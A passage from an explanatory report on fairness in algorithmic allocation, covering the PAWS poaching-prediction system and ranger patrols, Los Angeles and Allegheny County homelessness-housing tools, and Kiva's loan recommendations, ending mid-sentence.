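| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |

In a further trial at Srepok, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and in none of the low-risk ones. The differences between risk levels were statistically significant in both parks.

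The Srepok results are more convincing because rangers there covered similar distances at each level of risk in the first trial. In Murchison Falls, rangers covered about 5 kilometres per high-risk cell and 2.5 per low-risk cell. For every 100 kilometres patrolled there, they found poaching in about 9 high-risk cells, 10 medium-risk cells and 5 low-risk cells. Some of the predictions' apparent success in Murchison Falls may therefore be due to rangers searching high-risk cells more thoroughly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rangers already had a sense of which areas were worth the effort.

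In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This was good for the animals, but it is hard to tell how much the algorithm contributed, because the rangers were searching areas at all three levels of risk and there was no control group. The sanctuary also had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016. The trials did not test the planned routes either. At Srepok, the researchers gave rangers the coordinates of each area and let them decide how to patrol it.

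### PAWS since 2019

In 2019 the researchers expected PAWS to become part of SMART within about a year, and hoped to reach 800 parks. Progress seems to have been slower. SMART, the partnership behind the software, later described the PAWS team's visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, when a beta version was available for testing with SMART 7. Poachers there use guns instead of snares, and illegal logging is a major problem, so the team had to adapt its predictions to different crimes.

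*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new prediction model, which the researchers plan to test in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. They intend to keep patrol effort similar across risk levels, which would avoid the problem with the earlier Ugandan trials. The paper reports no field results, and the researchers say they will add the model to SMART only if the trials succeed.

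SMART is due to be replaced. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reported in March that SMART, then in use at 1,200 sites, would merge with EarthRanger, a similar platform, into a product called SERCA. The developers expected to begin releasing SERCA before the end of 2026 and to phase out SMART later. The article does not mention PAWS, so it is unclear whether SERCA will include the poaching predictions.

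### Which species should patrols protect?

PAWS originally gave every detection the same value, whichever animals lived nearby. After the work at Srepok, park managers and conservation biologists told the researchers that patrols should focus on vulnerable species. In *Ranked Prioritization of Groups in Combinatorial Bandit Allocation*, Xu, Biswas and colleagues (2022) called the lack of this focus "a key oversight" in their earlier work. In the part of Srepok they mapped, the places with the most snares were often not those with the most elephants, so a plan that maximised detections would mainly protect muntjac (a small deer) and wild pigs, which are much more common.

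The managers' preference resembles the principle of greatest need, with a species' risk of extinction as the measure of need. To put it into an objective, Xu and colleagues define the benefit to species g as

benefit_g = d_g1 × μ₁ + d_g2 × μ₂ + …,

where d_g1 is the share of that species' animals living in area 1 and μ₁ is the chance that patrols detect snares there. They then take every pair of species, subtract the benefit to the lower-ranked one from the benefit to the higher-ranked one, and average the results to get a priority score P. The planner maximises

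λ × (μ₁ + μ₂ + …) + (1 − λ) × P.

When λ is 1, only detections count. Lower values give more weight to the ranking of species.

In an invented park with two areas, rangers can patrol only one of them.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting snares | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of the park's elephants | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the park's wild pigs | 20% | 80% |
| Benefit to elephants | 0.24 | 0.10 |
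| Benefit to wild pigs | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Priority score P | 0.18 | −0.30 |

With λ at 0.8, the south scores 0.34 and the north about 0.28, so the rangers go south. With λ at 0.6, the north scores 0.25 and the south 0.18, so they go north. The decision changes when λ falls below about 0.71.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with data from Srepok, using 25 locations and four species. They ranked elephants first, followed by banteng (a wild ox), muntjac and wild pigs. The method improved outcomes for endangered species by up to 38 per cent over existing methods. Lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.7 nearly doubled the priority score and reduced detections by less than 10 per cent. An algorithm that only maximised detections had a lower priority score than choosing patrols at random. These results come from simulations in which the researchers assumed that they knew where the animals were.

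The objective can also penalise a patrol that protects one species without harming another, which a park manager might not expect. In the invented park, a patrol in the south has a negative score when λ is below 0.375, because it protects pigs more than elephants. The algorithm would then leave the south unpatrolled even if rangers had time to spare. Limits on the gap between groups had a similar effect in the work with homeless young people, reducing the number of people reached in both groups.

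An agency could avoid this by giving each species a positive weight and adding up the weighted benefits. If elephants counted three times as much as pigs, the north would score 0.78 and the south 0.70, so elephants would come first but patrols in the south would still have value. But agencies often lack the data to decide how much more one species should count than another, which is why Xu and colleagues used a ranking. They do cite one proposal to make enforcement 2.5 times as strict for urial, a wild sheep, as for red deer.

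Priority also takes time to have its full effect. The algorithm has to learn where snares are, so it begins by maximising detections and gradually phases in the ranking. The ranking has half its final weight in the eighth round of patrols and 90 per cent in the thousandth. If each round lasted a day, reaching 90 per cent would take nearly three years, which may be too long for a small population of elephants.

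### How rangers share the work and the danger

Predictions of poaching tell an agency where to send a patrol but not which rangers should go. Biswas, Killian and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness for Workers Who Pull the Arms*, extend the restless bandit, the model behind ARMMAN's calls, to cover this choice. Each ranger has her own cost for each area, such as the distance she would have to walk, and a daily limit on her total cost. The objective is to do as much good as possible while keeping the rangers' workloads similar:

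highest total cost of any ranger − lowest total cost of any ranger ≤ ε.

The limit ε must be at least the highest cost of any single task, because otherwise one long walk could exceed it.

The algorithm computes a Whittle index for every pair of ranger and area. It adjusts these scores for rangers who depend on each other, such as one who clears undergrowth and another who uses a metal detector to find the snares beneath it. Without this adjustment, clearing undergrowth would seem worthless because it finds no snares by itself. Rangers then take turns, and each receives the best remaining area that fits within her limit.

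In small simulations, this method achieved at least 81 per cent of the highest possible reward. In larger ones, with 50 to 150 areas, it kept workloads within the limit up to almost five times as often as a method that ignored fairness, and lost about 6 per cent of the reward. Biswas and colleagues prove that the method is optimal and fair when all workers have the same costs and abilities, but they don't prove this for workers who differ.

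In one example, the method fails. Three workers share 50 tasks. Every task costs one worker 1 unit and the other two 5 units each, and no worker's total cost may exceed 40. After eight turns each, the two workers with higher costs have reached that limit. The remaining 26 tasks all go to the third worker, whose total cost is then 34. The gap in cost is 6, just over the 5 allowed. A ranger might be more struck that one person has 34 tasks and her colleagues have 8 each.

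The limit also applies to each day separately. If ε is 5 kilometres, the same ranger could walk 5 kilometres further than a colleague every day, or 1,000 kilometres further over 200 working days. To prevent this, an agency would have to limit the running total of the difference as well.

Danger is harder to include than distance. An agency could count it as a burden, but it would need to estimate the chance of meeting armed poachers in each area, and rangers might reasonably refuse to exchange a dangerous patrol for several long ones. During the first month of trials at Srepok, rangers confiscated a gun and saw three groups of poachers. A March 2026 report listed on Mongabay's *Wildlife rangers* page gave staff accounts of an assault on Upemba National Park that killed seven people. A system that directs rangers to the areas with the most poaching may well increase their exposure to such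 violence.

The paper's definition of fairness is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from computer scientists, and Biswas and colleagues do not report asking rangers what they consider a fair share. Some rangers may prefer equal distances, while others may want the most experienced people to take the dangerous areas, or want extra pay for going there.

### Areas with poor records

Rangers tend to patrol places that are easy to reach or where they have found poaching before. The maps in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* include many areas that rangers never patrolled. If an algorithm learns only from past finds, it may keep sending rangers to familiar areas and miss poaching elsewhere.

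The 2019 version of PAWS could make this worse. Suppose a familiar area has a predicted chance of detection of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a neglected area has 0.36 with an uncertainty of 0.8. With β at 0.5, the familiar area is worth about 0.29 and the neglected one about 0.22. The neglected area falls to second place only because rangers have rarely been there. Xu and colleagues note that an agency can also use the same calculation to find where more data would be most useful.

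The obvious remedy is to send patrols where the model is least certain. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) reports in a note on ethics that a team including some of the PAWS researchers planned to do this, but conservation experts objected. The experts said that rangers could not spend time purely on gathering data, and had to put preventing poaching, logging and fishing first. On this view, an area has no claim to a patrol merely because rangers have neglected it. The paper doesn't name or quote the experts, but the note is one of the clearest statements of practitioners' priorities in this research.

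The researchers changed their plans and built an algorithm called LIZARD, whose patrols have to find poaching and improve the data at the same time. It scores each area by its average success so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

bonus = √(3 log t / 2n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times rangers have tried that level of effort there. Four times as many visits halve the bonus. PAWS lowers an area's value when its prediction is uncertain, while LIZARD raises it, so the two could rank the same neglected area very differently. LIZARD also uses results from areas with similar terrain, which reduces the need to visit every area many times.

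However, LIZARD does not make up for past neglect. Its bonus does not count ranger visits from before the algorithm was introduced, so neglected and familiar areas start with the same bonus. If it counted those visits, LIZARD could waste many early patrols on areas with little poaching, and the researchers feared that managers would then abandon it. In simulations based on Srepok data, with one team and 25 areas, LIZARD closed 93 per cent of the gap between relying on old records and following the best possible plan after 500 days of patrols.

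Kong and colleagues try to correct the records instead, by separating poaching from its detection. Let r be the chance that poaching is taking place in a cell and p the chance that a visit would detect it. Then

chance of finding nothing in n visits = (1 − r) + r × (1 − p)ⁿ.

If r is 0.5 and p is 0.2, one patrol that finds nothing in a cell lowers the chance of poaching there only to 44 per cent, so a model of this kind does not yet rate the cell as safe. Ten such patrols lower the chance to about 10 per cent.

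On a standard measure of predictive accuracy, the full model scored 7 per cent higher than the best alternative in Murchison Falls and 10 per cent higher in Queen Elizabeth National Park. But the researchers tested it on the cells with the most recorded poaching and the cells next to them, so the results don't show how well it would work in areas with few records, where the correction matters most.

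Other researchers are looking beyond patrols for information. Charles Emogor, one of Kong's co-authors, plans to use hunters' own reports of poaching, according to Schmidt Science Fellows' *Charles Emogor*. In *A Wrinkle in Space-Time*, Dilkina (2026) used maps made with local participants in Cameroon to study the illegal trade in pangolin scales, and identified possible trafficking hotspots missing from existing records. Local knowledge can thus correct the bias of patrol data, but it can also bring rangers or police to the places that people described.

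### People who live in and near the parks

Conservation researchers often use "equity" to mean fairness to local people, and divide it into recognition, procedure and distribution. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2018 guidance on protected areas uses the same division.

| Part of equity | What it requires | What it could mean for patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Respect for people's rights, identities and knowledge | Does the system treat local hunting rights and knowledge as legitimate? |
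| Procedure | A real part in decisions | Did residents help to decide what the system is for? |
| Distribution | A fair share of benefits and costs | Which villages gain from patrols, and which are searched most? |

Formal fairness criteria mostly concern distribution. An agency could check whether the number of searches and arrests, or the crop damage done by protected animals, differs greatly between villages. But searches spread evenly between villages could meet such criteria and might still be wrong if the residents had a right to hunt there.

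The objectives in the PAWS research count detections and, in the 2022 version, benefits to species, but have no term for residents. This matters because stronger patrols can reduce poaching in one cell but shift the risk to its neighbours, according to evidence cited by Kong and colleagues, so searches may follow that risk from one village to the next. Dilkina's study raises a similar concern. It found that food insecurity was among the factors that distinguished stages of the pangolin trade, and an agency could respond by sending either food or police.

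Some conservation organisations have acknowledged these problems. Staff of African Parks, the Wildlife Conservation Society and WWF attended a workshop in 2022 and helped write its report, *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023). The report calls for solutions that are equitable to the communities they affect, and for planning in which Indigenous and local people have real power. It also warns that AI can reinforce existing power structures. But most of the co-authors were academics, and a jointly written report can't show how much weight the three organisations give to equity when it conflicts with protecting animals.

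Evidence from residents is also limited. *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (Pulitzer Center, 2026; also published by Gizmodo) reports that people have used surveillance technology meant to protect animals against locals, with consequences from harassment to physical violence. It also reports that mass surveillance deprives communities of privacy, and that violent enforcement affects people whom colonial-era conservation had already marginalised. The article covers drones, satellite images and other tools, and does not show that PAWS caused any of this harm. It does suggest that an agency should find out how its rangers treat people before it gives the rangers better predictions of where to find people.

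The article also argues that enforcement can draw attention away from poverty and the loss of land, which lead people to poach. Okomu National Park in Nigeria has hired former illegal loggers and poachers as rangers (Fauvel, 2026, *Nigeria turns illegal loggers, poachers into park rangers*). One of them, James Leleghale Bekewei, now tracks hunters and loggers in the forest where he used to cut trees. Jobs like his may do more for fair distribution than any change to a patrol route, though only a few of the people who need work can get them.

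Technology can also start from what local people know. Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026) describes how Warddeken rangers in West Arnhem, Australia, have adopted AI for monitoring wildlife while still respecting local knowledge. In Nepal, the recovery of tigers has led to more conflict with people. Forest communities there have long listened for the alarm calls of deer and monkeys, and Mongabay's *AI tiger-warning system rooted in local knowledge stalls for lack of support* (2026) reports on an AI system that builds on this practice to warn people when a tiger is near. The system would protect residents directly, but it has stalled for lack of support.

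## What do housing officials, workers and clients say about the criteria?

In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) showed 13 housing policymakers in Los Angeles two proposed ways of allocating homes. One enforced allocation parity between racial groups, and the other enforced outcome parity. The policymakers generally welcomed the gains in equity but disagreed about which criterion was better, and many of their concerns were about things that neither criterion measures.

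### How Los Angeles matches people to housing

More than 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles County in 2024. The county had between 22,000 and 29,000 permanent homes for them, depending on the count, and most already had tenants. The most intensive help is permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with services such as case management. Rapid rehousing pays part of a person's rent for a limited time. People who get neither may receive other services, such as a place in a shelter.

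For years the process began with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). It has 35 questions about a person's housing history, health, risks and daily life, and the answers are converted into a score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more gave a person priority for supportive housing, and 4 to 7 pointed to rapid rehousing. Staff called matchers then chose someone for each vacant home. They considered the score, what the caseworker knew, and the funder's rules, since some homes are only for veterans or people with HIV. Each of the county's eight service areas had its own matchers until July 2024, when the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) took over matching for supportive housing.

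Ranking people by this score follows the principle of greatest need. Tang and colleagues point out that its cut-offs took no account of how many homes were available or how well people did in them. In their data for 2015 to 2017, supportive housing was available for about 9 of every 100 people assessed and rapid rehousing for about 14. OrgCode, the consultancy behind the VI-SPDAT, has repeatedly said that it did not intend the score to be used for matching people to homes.

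### A biased score and its replacement

According to Johnston and colleagues, white clients tended to score higher than others, and the score did not accurately reflect people's vulnerability. A matcher working down a list of scores could therefore reach a white client before an equally vulnerable Black client.

Service providers had little confidence in the VI-SPDAT score for clients of any race. USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) includes a survey of 45 providers from 18 agencies. Only 13 per cent thought the score worked very well for white clients, compared with 6 per cent for Black clients, 5 per cent for Native American clients and 4 per cent for Latino clients. The difference between white and Black clients is about three providers, so the survey is better evidence of general distrust than of the size of the racial bias.

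The survey was part of a three-year project to revise the questionnaire. Data scientists looked for the questions that best predicted jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death, with as little racial bias as possible. They worked with an advisory board, and nearly three-quarters of its members had been homeless. Community members thought an early version was too short and left out important topics. The final version has 19 questions, and the board reworded most of them to be clearer or less distressing. Eighteen case managers and 49 clients tried it in a pilot and responded well.

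LAHSA also stopped using the score to set the order in which people receive supportive housing. The score now helps to determine whether someone is eligible for it. Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) set out rules for prioritising and matching people. By April 2026, the 19-question version had replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults, according to a notice for *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*.

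Seattle's experience suggests that dropping a biased score does not end concerns about equity. The city and the surrounding county stopped using the VI-SPDAT to set priorities in October 2020 because its questions were invasive and it perpetuated racial inequity. From April 2023 they gave first priority to people who said they had been homeless longest. *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a presentation by the regional homelessness authority (KCRHA), lists "lack of equity" among the problems with that rule too.

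The Los Angeles researchers cautioned that, even with their new questionnaire, "fair prioritization is not the same as fair allocation of resources". An unbiased score can identify the most vulnerable people, but it can't determine which of them should get which home, or ensure that they do well there.

### Equal access to housing, unequal results

The 2018 report by LAHSA's committee showed that Black clients received permanent supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other racial groups but returned to homelessness at much higher rates. Officials who checked only for allocation parity would have found no disadvantage. Black people made up 9 per cent of the county's population and 40 per cent of its homeless population.

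Equal access rates can also hide unequal access among equally vulnerable people. If Black clients were more vulnerable on average, equal rates would leave more of the highly vulnerable among them without a home. An authority would have to compare people with the same level of need to detect this, and the comparison would be unreliable if the score used to measure need were racially biased.

The committee's finding was about people who had received supportive housing, while the latest version of the study by Tang and colleagues covers everyone who had been assessed. The study finds that, under past practice, Black and Hispanic people already had outcomes at least as good as those of white people, which seems to contradict the committee. But about 77 of every 100 people assessed had no prospect of either kind of housing, so the results are weak evidence of how well the homes served Black tenants.

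The two-year measure of success is also generous. Tang and colleagues count an outcome as good if the records show no new contact with an emergency shelter, a similar refuge or a street outreach team. They estimate that 54 per cent of people would have a good outcome without any housing help. Some of these people may have found a home, but others may have left the county or slept where no outreach worker met them.

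### The two proposed policies

The policies that Johnston and colleagues showed the policymakers came from an earlier version of the same study. Both policies give each home that becomes available to the first person in the queue for it. A person's queue depends on her chance of a good outcome with each kind of help, minus a "price" for the good that help could do somebody else, as in this invented example.

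| Kind of help | Her chance of a good outcome | Price | Chance minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services only | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Rapid rehousing | 58% | 5 | 53 |
| Supportive housing | 72% | 20 | 52 |

She joins the queue for rapid rehousing. Supportive housing would help her more, but others would probably gain more from it than she would. If too few people in her racial group were getting supportive housing, the fairness adjustment might lower the deduction from their scores for it from 20 to 18. Her score for supportive housing would then rise to 54, and she would join that queue instead.

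The policymakers heard that either policy would lead to about 300 more exits from homelessness than past practice, a 2 per cent increase. The later estimate of about 500 a year comes from the revised study. The researchers had tested both proposed policies only on past records.

The revised study also suggests that the choice between the criteria may be less stark than it appeared in the interviews. Jo and colleagues proved that strict allocation parity and strict outcome parity can rarely hold together. But Tang and colleagues test a weaker rule, under which each minority group must do at least as well as white people. In their simulations, a policy that applied this rule to access also satisfied it for outcomes. It produced good outcomes for 62.51 per cent of people, compared with 62.53 per cent with no fairness rule and 59.46 per cent under past practice. The researchers warn that this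 may not happen elsewhere, but Los Angeles officials who mainly want to protect minority groups would probably like to know about the option.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether pursuing the best overall results would neglect vulnerable people who respond poorly to help. It did not in their data, because the most vulnerable people also tended to gain most from housing. If that is right, Los Angeles has to choose between greatest need and greatest gain less often than the transplant service does.

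### What the policymakers said

Johnston and colleagues found their 13 participants through a contact at LAHSA. Ten advised the authority, and three represented leading service providers. Four had worked as matchers or caseworkers, and two had been homeless. In video interviews of about an hour, the interviewer first explained how a sensible goal can have unfair effects. For example, housing the people most likely to die on the street could favour white people, because doctors are less likely to diagnose various conditions in people of other races. The interviewer then showed participants charts of access and outcomes by race under past practice and under each proposed policy.

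The paper gives only two participants' reasons for or against a criterion. One felt better about allocation parity because the outcome estimates depend on past decisions. This participant said that if the authority had mostly housed white and Black people, Latino and Asian people could "get the short end of the stick". The other objected to allocation parity because "not every person needs permanent supportive housing".

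The worry about past decisions applies to both policies, since both use the same estimates to decide who within each group gets a home. Allocation parity at least secures each group's share, however poor the estimates are. The objection that needs differ is a good argument against equal rates, but it supports parity conditional on need just as much as equal results, and neither policy presented in the interviews was based on conditional parity. The officials interviewed had no consensus, but the interviews can't show how opinion divides among officials in general, or how many would have chosen a third option.

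Participants agreed more about whether to use AI at all. By the end of the interviews, all but one thought it could improve matching in some way. The one opponent thought a computer would break a human connection. Ten participants wanted people to stay involved in the decisions.

### What neither criterion measures

Allocation parity treats every supportive home as the same, so two groups that each receive 50 homes could satisfy it even if one group got all the better ones. One policymaker said that older homes tend to be in areas with fewer amenities. Another said that some kinds of help are harder for people of colour to use than for white people, which might partly explain why Black tenants return to homelessness more often. What is available also depends on where a person is, since some service areas build no housing. Five participants said that undocumented people can't get supportive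 housing at all.

Clients can also turn a home down. Policymakers gave examples of unsuitable offers, such as a shared shelter for someone who has spent years in jail, or a permanent home for a 19-year-old who will want to move on. If one group receives more unsuitable offers and so refuses more, equal offers will produce unequal access. An authority that attributed the refusals to personal choice would overlook the unsuitability of the offers.

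Many participants distrusted the records that any algorithm would learn from, and one called them "really crappy". A file may show that a client has a disability but not whether it is a missing leg or schizophrenia. Staff often record that they have housed someone but not whether the placement succeeded. Some agencies keep much better records than others, and one policymaker feared that this would disadvantage clients of the agencies with worse records. Both clients and case managers may also exaggerate answers to get a higher score.

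Missing records can make outcome parity misleading as well as hard to measure. One policymaker said outreach teams reached fewer Hispanic people than their share of the homeless population would suggest. If outreach workers seldom meet members of a group, they will record fewer of that group's returns to homelessness, and its outcomes will look better than they are. A policy designed to equalise recorded outcomes could then give the group fewer homes.

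Politicians sometimes intervene in individual cases. One participant said that when a politician calls about a client, "we have to do it", whatever the client's score. Formal criteria that compare groups would rarely detect this, because favouring one person among thousands barely changes a group's average.

The policymakers also disagreed about telling clients their place in a queue. In simulations of the proposed policy, people waited an average of 18 days for rapid rehousing and 30 for supportive housing, whereas past averages ranged from 213 to 373 days. The queues are short largely because the policy limits them to about as many people as there are expected to be homes for. Everyone else would learn at the start that they were not in line for a home. One participant feared that wrong estimates would break clients' trust. Another feared that people who expected a home soon would stop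 seeing their mental health workers. A third thought sharing the information could be dangerous but admitted they would want it if they were homeless.

The officials who would decide on such a policy may have changed since then. According to LAHSA, the federal housing department announced in June 2026 that it would suspend all funding to LAHSA and the wider Los Angeles system. On 1 July, a new county department took over the county funding that LAHSA had administered, as the department reported in *LA County Successfully Completes Transition of County-Funded Homeless Services Contracts* (2026).

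### What front-line workers and unhoused people said

People who work with a ranking system or depend on it for a home have raised different questions. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about a tool that a US county had used for more than two years. Twelve were or had been homeless, five worked for non-profit services, and four were county outreach workers. The researchers used comic strips to explain eight stages in the tool's design. Each strip had a blank panel for the participant's own ideas, followed by what the county had done.

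The tool uses government records to predict whether a person who stays homeless will, within a year, make more than four emergency room visits, have a Medicaid-funded psychiatric hospital stay, or go to jail. It turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10. The paper does not name the county, but the tool closely resembles the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2020.

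Participants generally agreed that the most vulnerable people should come first, although some rejected ranking people for something they considered a right. Participants mainly objected that the score did not measure vulnerability. One service provider thought it measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to homeless people. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. That person's health has probably become worse, but it would look better in the records.

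Others pointed out that people avoid services that have treated them badly, and one county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". One man left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times, and a woman said doctors had missed her cancer because they assumed she wanted opioids. Free clinics may keep no records that the county can use, and people who have just become homeless may have none.

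The tool does not use race, and participants disagreed about whether it should. One service provider asked how the county could call it equitable "when you're not even considering race". Several unhoused participants wanted the ranking to ignore race, including an African American participant who said that "everybody has their battles". This disagreement matters for the Los Angeles proposals, which can achieve parity only by treating people differently according to race.

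Workers also felt shut out of decisions about the tool. With the previous questionnaire, they and the service providers could discuss possible new questions at least once a year. The county did not explain to them how the new tool's score worked, and it discouraged them from overriding it. One worker had to make a special case for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. Comparing group averages would not reveal complaints like these.

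The participants came from one county, and the researchers found the unhoused ones through workers and services. People who avoid services were probably under-represented, even though several participants worried about them most. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has since confirmed part of the criticism. In *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a report on its updated tool, the department acknowledged that the earlier version had not effectively prioritised the people at highest risk of continued homelessness.

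A high score also does not guarantee suitable help. County workers told Kuo and colleagues that some people who scored 10 went into programmes with too little support because those programmes had more openings, and that some of these people found the experience traumatic. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes another risk in Allegheny County. Staff remove people from the waiting list after failing to reach them for 45 days, unless those people are in a shelter or an outreach programme. Someone without a phone could lose the place on the list that she got because of her score.

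*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that would gain more from it. It also describes an experiment in which 458 members of the public chose between pairs of homeless households from St Louis. Some favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured the one at lower risk. Seeing an algorithm's predictions moved undecided people towards the lower-risk household and made those with a clear preference follow it more strongly. Predictions can influence people's views on who should get help, so they may also have affected the answers of officials who saw them before being interviewed.

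Some researchers doubt that homelessness services should rank people by risk. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), a study of one city's services, criticises scores that sort clients by their deficits and argues for assessments based on relationships with clients. Such assessments would address many of the complaints in Kuo's study, but a city with too few homes would still have to decide who gets one.

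### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Allegheny County has worked with researchers on another system, which aims to help tenants before they lose their homes. The county's chief analytics officer, Katy Collins, wanted to direct limited rental assistance to "those who would most benefit", according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*. Previously, tenants had to apply, join a waiting list and prove that they were eligible. The county considered them in order of application, and many lost their homes before it reached them.

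*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that covers every tenant facing eviction, whether or not they have asked for help. The county could help about 100 people a month, so the model lists the 100 people most likely to use homelessness services within a year. Social workers would still make the decisions. The table shows the average number of people on a list of 100 who later used homelessness services, in tests on past data.

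| How the list is chosen | People who used homelessness services within a year |
|---|---|
| Best models | 20 |
| Most recent use of homelessness services | 15 |
| Longest time since a court allowed the eviction | 3 |
| At random | 2 |

The researchers used the third method to approximate the county's waiting list. In a typical group of tenants facing eviction, about 50 people became homeless without ever asking for help, and one of the best models would have found 28 per cent of them. From September 2022 the researchers ran a live test while the county allocated help as usual. Of the 100 people on the researchers' list, 22 used homelessness services within a year, and 17 of those 22 had neither applied for nor received rental assistance.

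Vajiac and colleagues defined fairness as equality of opportunity, meaning that the model should find the same share of the people in each group who will become homeless. For race, however, they aimed for more than equality. Black people made up 14 per cent of the county's population but 60 per cent of the tenants who became homeless in their data, so the researchers wanted the model to find a larger share of the at-risk Black tenants than of the at-risk white tenants. The ratios of these shares for the two best models were 1.34 and 1.14. With a ratio of 1.34, a list that found 20 per cent of the at-risk white tenants would find about 27 per cent of the at-risk Black tenants. Like ARMMAN's preference for poorer women, this priority would be unfair under a strict test of equality.

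The models identified at-risk women at about 0.9 times the rate of at-risk men. The researchers said this needed further attention, although they also described their system as fair across race and gender. The gap was much wider between people who had been homeless before and those who had not. One of the best models identified 55 per cent of previously homeless tenants who became homeless again, but only 4 per cent of those who became homeless for the first time. In one group from 2021, more than 80 per cent of the people who received rental assistance under the existing system had never been homeless. Following the model's list would therefore take much of the help away from people facing homelessness for the first time, and a check by race and gender would not show this.

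As another safeguard, outside experts review all the county's models for method and fairness, according to its director of human services, Erin Dalton. Vajiac and colleagues consulted members of the affected community and were seeking more of their views before a planned trial. The researchers wanted to compare people who received assistance with people who did not, but were reluctant to refuse eligible applicants at random. One alternative was to compare recipients with people who happened to call when the money had run out.

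Collins wanted to find the people who would benefit most, but the county's model finds those at highest risk. Dalton said that people at very high risk probably need more than money, while families with children can often avoid homelessness with financial help alone. Unlike in the Los Angeles data, the people in greatest need here may not be those who would gain most. A prediction of risk doesn't show who would, so the county has been refining the model to learn whom the payments help.

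Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the result as a proactive outreach system. An undated article by Data-Smart City Solutions describes it as a pilot, so it is unclear whether the county had adopted it permanently by 2026. Collins reported that many of the people helped in the pilot were still housed. This is encouraging but does not show that the payments kept them housed, because even among the 100 people at highest risk in the live test, 78 did not use homelessness services in the following year.

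## Do the people involved agree with each other?

Housing officials in Los Angeles disagreed about whether to equalise access to homes or outcomes for the people housed. Kiva is a US non-profit through which the public lends small sums to people with little access to banks. Its staff share the goal of widening that access, but they too disagree, with several conflicting ideas of what makes a loan recommendation fair.

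### How Kiva's recommendations direct money

By early 2026 Kiva had lent 2.4 billion dollars to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries, about 400 dollars each, according to *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026). Lenders choose loans on Kiva's website and most often lend the minimum of 25 dollars, so a 400-dollar loan may need 16 lenders. A request usually stays on the site for 30 days or until lenders have fully funded it. Kiva ranks loans in search results, displays rows of recommended loans, and emails suggestions to lenders who have been repaid.

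One employee said that Kiva tries to list slightly more loans than its lenders can fund, so some requests will not be fully funded, and the recommendations help determine which ones. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice*, an early description of work on this problem, Burke, Voida and colleagues (2020) predicted that different stakeholders would make competing claims about fairness.

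The four main groups of stakeholders are borrowers, lenders, Kiva itself, and the local organisations that find and support borrowers, which Kiva calls lending partners. The lending partner usually pays the borrower before the loan appears on the site, then uses the lenders' money to replenish its own funds. If a loan attracts too little money, the people most likely to suffer are those who would have borrowed from that partner next.

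### Where Kiva's staff disagree

In *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 employees from nine teams and sorted their views into four ideas of fairness.

| Idea of fairness | Which loans Kiva should promote | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Best consequences | Those that do the most good, or those most likely to be repaid | Borrowers in one case, lenders and Kiva in the other |
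| Equal opportunity | Those for people with the least access to finance | Borrowers |
| Character | Those for borrowers whom lenders consider worthy | Lenders |
| Duty | Those that Kiva's responsibilities require | Depends on which duties come first |

The researchers first tried to sort the interviews by stakeholder. When that failed, they took these categories from ethical theories common in machine-learning research. Other researchers might have chosen more or fewer, but the conflicts that staff described don't depend on how they are categorised.

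Even people who favour equal opportunity can disagree about what it requires. Women have less access to finance in much of the world, and about 80 per cent of Kiva's loans have historically gone to them. But on Kiva's site, women are much more likely than men to get the money they ask for. Promoting loans to women may therefore narrow the wider gap in access to finance while increasing women's advantage on the site. One employee said that men in some countries may need loans more, because a man may be his family's only earner. Small businesses in the United States also struggle to attract Kiva's lenders, although their owners live in a rich country.

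Staff also disagreed about risk. Kiva's own research had found that many of the loans that do the most good are also among the riskiest, which suggests a choice between helping borrowers and protecting lenders. One employee called this a fallacy, because a lender who gets her money back can lend it again. Suppose that she relends 25 dollars every time it returns, and that each loan has a chance r of being repaid in full and otherwise returns nothing. On average, her 25 dollars will fund

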